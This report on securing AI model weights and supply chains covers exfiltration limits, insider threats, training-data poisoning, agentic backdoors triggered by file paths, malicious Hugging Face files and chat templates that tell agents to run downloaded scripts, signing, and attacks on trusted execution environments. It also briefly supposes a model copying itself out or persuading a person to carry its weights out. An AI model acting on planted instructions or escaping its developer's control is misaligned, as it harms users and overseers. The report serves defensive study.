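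For SL4, RAND gives the example of limiting all outgoing data to 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a two-terabyte model, this is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25,000 bits per second, which is slower than a dial-up modem from the late 1990s. Copying all the weights would take 20 years, by which time the model would presumably be worthless.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a version rounded to 4 bits takes a quarter of the space and still performs decently. Many models also consist of parts that specialize in different inputs, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The table shows how much these shortcuts could reduce the data a thief must copy, assuming a two-terabyte file with 16-bit weights.

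| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 5% of the full size per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 20 years |
| All the weights, rounded to 4 bits | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the rounded weights | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days | 15 months |

A limit that seems to give 20 years of protection may give little more than one year. RAND therefore advises setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. The same shortcuts also make a theft easier to hide.

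It also matters whether a limit applies to each person or to everyone together. For SL3, RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take 1 gigabyte of results a month from a server that holds the weights, with at most 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 167 years to copy two terabytes of weights. An intruder who took over all 50 accounts would need 40 months, or two and a half months for the smallest version in the table. RAND's other example for SL3 would prevent this by limiting all researchers combined to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is under 20 gigabytes for two terabytes of weights.

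### Routes that avoid the limit

A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. RAND's measures for SL4 include removing USB ports or filling them with glue, and keeping personal devices away from the machines. The SL5 draft reduces the risk of theft over the network but may increase the risk of physical theft, because staff would have a legitimate reason to carry the weights out of the building whenever a transfer exceeded the limit.

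Encryption protects such a disk only while the thief lacks the key, and a 256-bit key would pass through a 25-kilobit-per-second connection in about a hundredth of a second. Thiergart and colleagues want two authorized people to approve any operation that involves the weights or their keys, so a dishonest employee would have to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague.

Limits also fail if another copy exists without them, such as in a backup or on a research server. RAND's measures for SL3 therefore keep the weights in a few centrally managed places and allow at most 20 people to make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. These rules make it harder for one insider to act alone, though they cannot stop all 20 from being bribed or threatened.

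Background checks and monitoring can reduce the risk from insiders but not remove it. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, other people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. Better reporting might have caught some of those thefts earlier, but in most cases colleagues apparently had nothing to report. The figure covers only insiders who were caught, and more careful insiders may have given fewer signs.

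A developer's own security cannot protect copies of the weights that the developer has given to others. RAND cites two leaks of highly capable models, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both reportedly began with people who had received the weights legitimately, so a limit on traffic from the developer's data center would not have prevented either.

Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous agents as insiders, because these agents work inside the system with real permissions. Thiergart and colleagues consider a model that tries to copy itself out. A hardware limit works as well against such a model as against a human, since it does not depend on who is sending the data. But an agent could get around the limit by persuading a person to carry a disk out.

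The research ideas behind a model are much harder to contain than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these ideas algorithmic insights and list 44 attack vectors for them, most of which also apply to weights. Six are specific to insights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, and learning from former employees. An idea that took a company years to develop may fit into a few sentences, so no limit on outgoing data could keep it from leaking.

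Insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power a model needs. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A thief who has the weights can use the model at once, whereas a stolen insight helps only those with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. However, the insight can improve every model they build afterwards.

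The main way to protect insights is compartmentalization, dividing information so that few people know all of it. The framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues starts with informal need-to-know sharing and ends, at the highest level, with physically isolated facilities whose staff cannot work on more than one of the most sensitive projects. They based it partly on a workshop with 20 experts, who disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worth the disruption.

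Outsiders can also imitate a model by collecting its answers and training another on them, which requires no access to the weights at all.

### The cost to research and connectivity

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and that developers could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful. Both views can be right for different uses of a model, because the harm depends on how much data has to leave the protected area.

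A research team that needs only text answers would probably barely notice the bandwidth limit. If a token takes up about 4 bytes, a 25-kilobit connection can carry almost 800 tokens per second, enough for about 16 people to receive 50 tokens per second each. Compressing the text would allow more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest other ways to send less data, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or sending out summaries instead of raw results.

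The same connection could not serve millions of customers. A developer could run many protected copies of the model, each with its own limit, but an intruder who controlled 1,000 of them could take a different piece from each and assemble all two terabytes in about a week. The SL5 draft avoids this problem by allowing no publicly accessible systems on the network. Its main intended user is a company whose AI does most of its research, and Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. A company that depends on sales to pay for its computers may not be able to reserve its best models for internal use.

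Training across several sites is the hardest case. According to Guo and Tomlinson, Microsoft connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber so they can train a model together almost in real time. The sites have to exchange weight updates, and a full set contains one number for each weight, so it can be as large as the model. A limit that prevents theft would therefore also block this exchange. Thiergart and colleagues mention synchronizing the sites once a day by carrying disks between them but call the idea speculative. They are also unsure whether long-distance connections can be made secure enough against a major state. If they can't be, a company might have to choose between SL5 and training on more chips than one site can power.

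Security also slows researchers down in less visible ways. Popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives its users full access to the weights, which the SL3 measures do not allow outside an isolated room. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. For SL3, RAND also suggests a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the staff, whichever is larger. At the top level, measures to protect insights include travel restrictions and living quarters on site, which could drive away the researchers whose ideas the company wants to protect.

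The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that theft is irreversible and preparation is slow. A company can later relax a limit that proves unnecessary, but it cannot recall a stolen model or redesign its chips in the week it discovers an intruder. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want companies to prepare the buildings, hardware and staff so that they could switch to SL5 within six months, but do not ask every company to operate at that level now.

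The case against limiting outbound data is that the drawbacks are certain, while the benefit depends on an attack that may never come or may take another route. The protection is also worth less if competitors will soon publish an equally capable model. These objections are strongest against strict limits on systems that serve the public, and much weaker for systems that store copies of the weights and old checkpoints, because those rarely need to send anything out. A developer could therefore isolate the storage systems first, with little disruption to its research or customers.

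## Training, model files and their signatures

A developer that keeps its weights secret can still end up with a compromised model, because the tampering may have happened before the weights existed. An attacker can tamper with the training data, the training process, or the finished file in storage or transit.

| Point of tampering | Example | What a later recipient could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | An attacker posts web pages that teach the model a hidden rule | Usually nothing until a request sets off the rule |
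| Training process | A corrupted software package changes the data during a run | Perhaps an inconsistency in the training records, if the developer shares them |
| Finished file | Someone alters the weights or adds a program to the file | A mismatch with the developer's signed list of files, or code that a scanner recognizes |

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means adding material to the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The attacker often wants a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

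An attacker may need about the same number of poisoned documents to corrupt a large model as a small one. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which made larger models seem harder to poison because they train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, while 100 documents had no such effect. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

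Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and it does limited harm. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

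They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers without the attacker planting anything. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the backdoor worked after all the clean training.

| Model size | File path trigger | Rare string trigger |
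|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. An average success rate of about 8% per attempt could therefore produce the 92.7%. Even that lower rate is serious, because a deployed agent handles many tasks and the attacker may need only one success to take over a machine.

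The poison's effect depended heavily on its wording. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix, produced the 92.7%, while sample conversations showing the agent obeying the trigger reached only 3.2%. The more effective form is also harder for developers to filter out of their data, because ordinary prose stands out less than a fake conversation.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned models never issued the malicious command. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

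The two experiments suggest that the amount of poison needed depends on the behavior. The 0.1% in the agent experiment came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as the gibberish attack needed. With only 2,500 documents, the largest agent still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run with the rare string, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced the command on only 0.8% of prompts, so the difference is probably noise. Larger models did not resist poisoning better in either experiment. Leading commercial models are much larger than any of these, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test on one.

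An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that they could do this by posting in public discussion sections on other people's websites. Developers filter and deduplicate web data, so the paper also introduces a method to estimate how much planted text would survive. Experiments that insert poison directly into the training data bypass these steps.

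The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that developers keep a manifest of their training data, listing each source, its version, a fingerprint of its contents and any processing. If someone later discovers that a source was malicious, the developer can look up which models were trained on it. The manifest would not identify a poisoned page, because the page has a valid fingerprint like any other.

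### Tampering during training

Someone with access to the training process can change a model without touching the stored data. Developers mix data sources in set proportions, such as 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from news and 5% from forums. An intruder who changed these proportions would change what the model learns, but every data file would still match the manifest. A corrupted software package could also alter the data as the training program reads it, or an insider could swap a checkpoint between two stages of training. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises developers to record the proportions securely, and to sign each checkpoint and verify it before the next stage.

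The coalition describes these threats but does not measure them. The nearest experimental evidence concerns backdoors planted by researchers. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which such backdoors survived later safety training. An insider who controls the training run presumably has an easier task than an outsider posting web pages, since the insider can choose when and how often the model trains on the poisoned data.

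Changes made after the main training can also create security risks. Developers often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to save memory. According to *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized. A developer that releases a quantized model but tests only the full-precision version can therefore miss the bad behavior. Merging several models by averaging their weights can also pass on a backdoor from one of them.

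### Malicious model files

Model files in pickle, a widely used Python format, can contain code as well as weights. This code can run while the file loads, so a malicious file can infect a computer before anyone queries the model. The newer safetensors format prevents this attack by storing only the weights.

*Models Are Codes* (2024) reports an early large-scale count of malicious files on Hugging Face, the most widely used public site for sharing models. During three months of scanning, its detection system flagged 91 models as malicious, about one in 7,700 of the more than 705,000 it analyzed. Of the 91, 76 used variants of pickle. The system also found 9 malicious scripts for loading datasets. The models and scripts were all published between March 2022 and June 2024.

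*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) gives a newer count. Its scan of 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 2,600. The paper describes two of these as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer and had 108 downloads in three days. It was presented as a language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes, so checking its size would have raised suspicion. Scans of 40,000 models on two other sites, ModelScope and Kaggle, found no malicious ones.

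The two scans used different methods and covered different periods, so the higher rate does not show that malicious uploads have tripled. The count of 41 is also an undercount. Ali and Case's tool runs each model and monitors its effects on the computer, which can miss a malicious program that crashes or waits for a particular input. When they checked 10,000 models with other scanners as well, they confirmed eight malicious models, of which their tool had detected five.

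The other scanners search files for suspicious instructions without running them. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, recognized 56% of the 41 malicious models. This comparison favors Ali and Case's tool, since the 41 are the models it caught. On a separate collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, PickleScan found 79 of the malicious ones and raised 16 false alarms, while their tool found 47 and raised none. Many of the 37 it missed did only harmless things when run, such as printing a message. False alarms are a serious problem at scale. In the check of 10,000 models, the other scanners together flagged 565, with about 70 false alarms for every real case.

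In November 2026 a security researcher named Düzgün reported five malicious repositories (project folders) after scanning 3.27 million on Hugging Face, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report. This scan checked for different tricks, so its low count does not contradict the earlier counts. In one campaign, the attackers appended a Windows program to the model file, after the weights, in a place that the software that runs models does not read. They then changed the chat template, the text that formats each request for the model, so that it instructed the model to start every answer with a command that would extract and launch the program. The model otherwise responded normally, and a user who never ran the command was safe. In the other campaign, the template instructed AI agents to download and run a script themselves.

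According to 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, the attackers changed the template only on November 26, after people had begun downloading the models. A single check on first download would have missed that change. The five repositories had 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed them.

A malicious project can also put its code in a separate script rather than in the weights. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that OpenAI had just released. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy reused OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though The Hacker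 News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the attackers may have inflated that number to make the copy look trustworthy.

### How signing works

A digital signature lets a recipient check that files are the ones a particular developer released. The process has four steps:

1. The developer computes a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24d and the hash of "Hello" with 185f8d.
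2. The developer lists the file names with their hashes and signs the list with a private key, which nobody else should have.
3. The developer publishes the files, the list and the signature, along with a public key that anyone can use to check the signature.
4. Before loading the model, the recipient checks the signature on the list, computes the hash of each file again and compares the results with the list.

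The list has to include chat templates, settings and scripts as well as the weights, since the recent attacks used those parts.

Suppose a company downloads a signed agent from a public site where an intruder has changed a single weight since the developer signed the files. The changed file's hash no longer matches the one in the signed list, so the company refuses to load the model. The intruder could replace the list too, but could not sign the new one without the developer's private key.

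As with signed firmware, a valid signature on model files shows only who approved them. Suppose an attacker planted poisoned documents in the training data months earlier. The developer trained the model, saw normal test results and signed the files. Nobody has tampered with the files, so every hash matches, and the company loads a model with a working backdoor.

The most important trust boundary for a model's behavior therefore lies before signing, where outside data, software and checkpoints enter training. Since no filter will catch all poison, Hu and colleagues also recommend a boundary between an agent and the computer it controls. The agent would have few permissions, and a person would approve risky commands. These limits could stop a malicious command however the model learned it.

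A signature also helps only if the recipient knows whose it should be. The makers of the fake Privacy Filter could have signed their files with their own key, and a check against that key would have passed. A careful recipient would get OpenAI's public key from OpenAI, not from the page offering the download. Even then, a thief with the developer's private key could sign any file as the developer.

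Signatures are most useful when the site hosting the files is itself compromised. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. If the intruders had replaced model files, they might also have been able to replace any hashes stored beside them, but they could not have forged a signature made with a key kept elsewhere.

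The recipient also has to check the same files it loads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws in Diffusers, a popular library that inspected a model's settings in one request and fetched the model in the next. An attacker who changed the settings in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two requests could get malicious code past the check. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026 by moving the check to when the code loads.

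Signing is far from routine. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* notes that no standard is widely adopted and that many models come without any integrity check. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, analyzed 753 online posts about security in AI projects and found that problems with models and data often had no concrete solution.

### Records of each production step

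Provenance records can show how a file was made, which a signature on the finished file cannot. Two systems from ordinary software, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), provide a starting point. With in-toto, a project's owner signs a plan that lists the production steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a record with the hashes of its input and output files. SLSA sets levels of assurance for provenance records. The first level requires only that a record exists, while higher levels require the build service to sign it and to protect the signing process from the service's users.

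For a model, the steps might be cleaning the data, training and quantizing. If someone swapped the checkpoint between training and quantizing, the file hash recorded after training would differ from the one recorded before quantizing, and comparing the two would reveal the swap. Checking only the signature on the finished file would miss it.

These records are only as reliable as the machines and people that produce them. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an attacker who controls a training cluster can produce a poisoned checkpoint with a complete set of valid records. They cite a software attack from early 2026, when attackers compromised the automated system that builds LiteLLM, a library for connecting to many AI models, and published a release that stole passwords and keys. Because such a build system normally signs the releases, attackers who control it can put valid signatures on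 malicious code.

A bill of materials for AI lists the datasets, models and software that went into a system, so a company can quickly check whether it uses a component with a known flaw. But a supplier can forge the list or leave something out, and a very detailed list can help attackers choose a target.

### Why models are harder to verify than programs

Cesarano and Monperrus identify four gaps that keep these methods from working as well for models as for ordinary software.

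They call the first verifiability. An independent expert can rebuild many programs from their source code and compare hashes, and a difference suggests tampering. This does not work for trained models, because two honest training runs with the same data and settings produce different weights. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Parallel processors do not always add in the same order, and the tiny differences grow over millions of training steps.

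Traceability is the ability to find everything an item came from and everything made from it. Existing record systems are built on the assumption that each item has one parent, but a merged model inherits from every model that went into it, and a distilled model inherits from both its teacher and its training data. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software could list those models.

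The versioning gap concerns parts that work only in certain combinations. An adapter, for example, needs the exact base model it was trained with, but no package manager enforces this, and the wrong pairing may give bad answers without an error message. This worsens the last gap, observability. If a company changes its document index, its safety filter and its instructions to the model in the same two weeks and the answers get worse, standard monitoring will not show which change caused it. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest labeling every answer with the versions of the parts that produced it.

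They propose isolating the training step for verifiability. Experts could repeat the steps that always give the same result, such as preparing the data and quantizing, and compare hashes as they would for a program. Training would need other evidence, such as records from secure hardware or a statistical comparison with a second run. This comparison might catch a run that used the wrong data or settings throughout, but it probably wouldn't catch a well-hidden backdoor, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored almost the same as clean ones.

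### When the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights makes stealing them pointless and lets anyone compute hashes, scan the files and run as many tests as their budget allows, without the developer's permission. Outsiders still cannot try every possible backdoor trigger, and reading the weights does not reveal how the model will behave.

Many people run a modified copy of a model instead of the original. As of January 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 180,000 quantized models, according to Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation*, and third parties had redistributed many of them. Quantizing a model changes every weight file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The person who made the copy can sign it, but users then have to trust that person as well as the developer. Users could instead download the signed original and quantize it themselves.

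Some people modify models to remove their safeguards. The security company ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and they had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same model repeatedly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found more than 11,000 uncensored models by tracing which models people had fine-tuned, merged or compressed from others, a method that can also find models not labeled as uncensored. Signing does not discourage this use, because people who choose an uncensored model do not want the developer's original.

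A developer that discovers a backdoor in a hosted model can take the model offline. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but existing copies will keep running. Because of the traceability gap, the developer also cannot identify all the models that others have built from the backdoored version, so some users of those models may never hear about the problem.

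## Running weights on hardware that others control

A developer that keeps its weights private may still have to run them on someone else's machines. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, and some customers want the model in their own data center so that their records never leave it. Encryption protects the weights in transit and in storage, but they must be decrypted before a chip can compute with them.

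### The three-party problem

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes three parties with conflicting needs. The model owner wants to hide the weights and the model's design from the other two. The data owner, usually the customer, wants to hide the prompts and answers. The service provider runs the machines and wants to assure the others that it cannot read any of this. But methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models, so the weights and the prompt must be in readable form in the same place during the computation.

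Confidential computing makes the weights and prompts readable only inside a hardware-protected area of the machine, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts this area's memory and blocks access by the operating system and administrators. On an AI server, the TEE typically combines a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that runs on a physical one) with a GPU in confidential mode, and the link between them is encrypted.

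The owners of the weights and prompts also need evidence that a remote machine has such an area and runs the right program in it, which attestation provides.

### From startup to decryption

Suppose a hospital wants to use a developer's model on a cloud company's servers. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a key-release service. The cloud company can then keep the encrypted file on ordinary disks. To run the model, the machines go through five steps:

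1. The server starts the protected area and computes a hash of each piece of software that it loads. These hashes are called measurements.
2. The hardware signs a report of the measurements with a secret key, which depends on the hardware root of trust. The report also contains a temporary public key that the protected area has just created.
3. The key-release service checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
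4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the protected area can decrypt it.
5. The program in the protected area decrypts the weights, loads them into the GPU and starts answering requests.

Each step relies on different people, and a failure at any of them can expose the weights.

| Step | Who the step relies on | What a failure could expose |
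|---|---|---|
| Measuring the software | The makers of the processor and its firmware | Weights and prompts, because altered software could pass as the approved version |
| Signing the report | The chip maker, which has to keep the signing key secret | Weights and prompts, because a thief with the key could vouch for an unprotected machine |
| Comparing the values | Whoever maintains the approved list | Weights and prompts, if the list includes a program with a known flaw |
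| Releasing the key | The service's administrators and anyone who can edit its rules | Every copy of the weights encrypted with that key |
| Decrypting and running | The authors of the program, and the makers of the processor and GPU | Weights and prompts, through a bug or a hidden function |

The hospital protects its prompts separately. Its software checks the signed report and encrypts each prompt so that only the protected area can decrypt it. If the cloud company decrypts the prompts before forwarding them, it can read them no matter how well the weights are protected.

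The location of the key-release service affects who could decrypt the weights. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but an intruder who took over the developer's cloud account could edit the release rules and decrypt the weights. The cloud company could also bypass the rules. Running the service on the developer's own machines avoids both problems, but the developer then has to build it securely and check the reports correctly.

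The service can also run inside the protected area, so the key never leaves that area. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this setup, but it is hard to build because some protected areas have no permanent storage. Wherever the service runs, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline until someone needs it.

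The parties also have to agree on the program that handles the weights and prompts. If the developer builds it alone, the hospital cannot be sure that the program doesn't copy prompts, and if the cloud company builds it alone, the developer cannot be sure that it doesn't copy the weights. One solution is for every party to read the source code, build the program independently and compare the results. This works because the program, unlike the weights, can be made to build identically each time.

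Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* addresses two gaps that attestation leaves. A machine can change after it starts, so Microsoft treats a released key as a lease that expires if fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. An approved machine can also load a poisoned model, so the key-release service should check the weights' provenance as well as the machine's state.

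### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture is a recommended design for developers deploying private models in their customers' data centers. It uses confidential computing, which NVIDIA says protects both the developer's model and the customer's data. In NVIDIA's comparison, a hosted API protects only the model, while open weights on the customer's machines protect only the data.

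NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control among seven parties:

| Party | What it controls | What others trust it to do | What it should not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the software in the protected virtual machine, and the key-release policy | Define the approved workload | The customer's systems, stored data or logs |
| Enterprise data owner | Approved users and rules for handling data | Decide which data may enter and what the service may log | Readable weights or their keys |
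| Platform operator | Servers, firmware updates, network and storage | Keep the service available and launch it correctly | Readable weights, keys or working memory |
| Confidential computing software provider | Startup, measurement and attestation software | Measure correctly and supply patches | Model keys, unless it runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | The gateway, the application and its logging | Follow the customer's data rules | Readable weights or their keys |
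| Key-release authority | Approved values, release rules and the key store | Enforce the rules and keep an audit record | Administrative control of the servers, by default |
| End user | Prompts and files | Submit only authorized data | The model's internals or administrative control |

These parties are roles, and one company can hold several. A bank that runs the model in its own data center is both the data owner and the platform operator. If it also ran the key-release service, it could approve its own software to copy the weights. The developer therefore has to run that service itself or find someone both sides trust to run it.

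The bank also takes a risk, because the model provider supplies the software that processes the bank's data. NVIDIA acknowledges that the design does not protect against a malicious software image from the model provider. The bank can restrict the machine's network connections, and NVIDIA suggests that high-security customers may want a source code review, an outside audit or evidence from reproducible builds.

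NVIDIA also excludes side-channel and physical attacks, vulnerable code inside the protected area, applications that log prompts, and dishonest or compromised administrators of the key-release service. The platform operator can still switch the machine off, so the design doesn't guarantee availability.

Cohere's *Security Model* describes the AI company's commercial hosted service, which is designed so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read customers' prompts. Its trusted computing base, the set of components customers must still trust, includes the processor and GPU with their firmware, an Intel service that checks attestation reports, the system that builds the software, the software itself, and the customer's own computer. Cohere's part of the code is open source, but some of the low-level firmware is not. Attestation can confirm that firmware's version, but customers cannot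 inspect it for flaws.

### The cost in speed

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured an overhead below 7% for most language-model queries on NVIDIA's Hopper chips. Newer measurements range from almost nothing to about 40%, depending largely on the software.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of a server with eight B200 chips, conducted for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. Confidential mode reduced output by about 1–3% with well-configured software, but often by 30–40% with standard software. Training on eight chips slowed by 10–13% because the chips had to encrypt the large amounts of data they exchanged.

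Most of the avoidable cost comes from the instructions that the processor sends to the GPU. Each one takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, a model normally took 4.5 milliseconds for each step of generating text, and each step involved about 185 instructions:

added time = 185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A measured delay of 2.3 milliseconds reduced output by a third. Software that bundles the instructions can avoid most of this delay. In a simplified test, bundling cut the added time per step from 141% to 4%. Serving more requests at once also spreads the delay over more work. *EnclaveX* (2026) similarly reports that the penalty on the H200 shrank as batches and inputs grew.

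Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), researchers at Mozilla, measured a larger slowdown on a single H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Throughput was 15.0% lower for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17.5% lower for one with 30 billion. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed.) Users waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first token. The researchers did not trace the cause, so it is unclear how much software improvements would have helped. They suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity at first, then testing with real workloads.

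An overhead of a few percent therefore seems achievable on current chips, but a company that turns on confidential mode without adjusting its software may see a much larger slowdown. None of these speed tests measured whether the protection works.

### Physical attacks

Someone who can open a server may be able to defeat its protection cheaply. In *Poster* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues summarize TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Their device cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They demonstrated attacks on recent Intel and AMD servers.

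The researchers extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine. The machine's attestation reports rely on this key, so the researchers could then sign false reports that unprotected machines were protected. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from another computer while running the workload without protection. A key-release service that relied on these reports could have sent them the key to a model's weights.

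The weakness is that server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, another physical attack disclosed in 2025. An earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted such attacks, but chip makers changed the encryption method to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel has indicated that a software update cannot fix the problem in current processors.

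Intel and AMD consider physical attacks on the memory bus outside the protection they promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the company's position on these attacks has not changed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. AMD sometimes goes beyond its threat model, though. In December 2025, it released firmware updates against a different attack that also required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

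The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) rejects the vendors' argument in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to guard against. The strength of his objection depends on who holds the machine. A cloud company's locked and guarded building makes it hard for outsiders to attach a device, although the developer then has to trust the company's staff. In NVIDIA's on-premises design, the customer holds the machine and may also be the party most able to steal the weights. NVIDIA's claim to protect both sides is therefore weakest for a developer that distrusts its customer.

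Some operators have responded by accepting reports only from processors in known, secure locations. This makes TEE.fail harder to carry out, but the developer then also has to trust the building and its guards.

### Software and side-channel attacks

Chip makers do claim to protect against malicious software on the host machine, so software attacks are harder for them to dismiss. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root attestation secret without physical access from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to offer the company's current form of protection. Anyone with the secret can forge a report for any firmware version, so a report that the firmware is up to date no longer proves anything about that chip.

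AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack first exploits a vulnerability that was already public. That does not make the affected chips' reports trustworthy, and a cautious key-release service could refuse to send keys to Milan machines. Newer chips have had problems too. According to AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, a malicious hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) could undermine the integrity of protected data on the company's fourth- and fifth-generation server processors.

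A side-channel attack infers secrets from by-products of a computation, such as its timing, power use or radio emissions. *PAGE404* (2026) describes one on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, which can be divided between customers. A spy program in one partition could identify, with 94% accuracy, which of ten workloads was running in a neighboring partition. NVIDIA acknowledged the report. Cohere gives each customer dedicated machines, so customers don't share a chip.

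The researchers also made two cooperating programs pass data between partitions at 8,500 bits per second. That is far too slow to copy a large model's weights but fast enough to leak their encryption key, if malicious code inside the protected area can read it.

Other side channels could reveal the weights more directly. *Kraken* (2026) extracts information about weights from GPUs' electromagnetic emissions, measured at close range. Its longer-range tests on a language model are exploratory, so they do not show that a thief could copy a large model this way.

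NVIDIA excludes side channels from its threat model, and Cohere lists them as a remaining risk. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to research on Intel's protected virtual machines, describes the techniques as already known and outside AMD's threat model. AMD advises developers to avoid programs whose timing or memory use depends on secret data. This advice leaves much of the protection to software authors, and the program that serves a large model contains a lot of code that its operator did not write.

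### Secure weight modules

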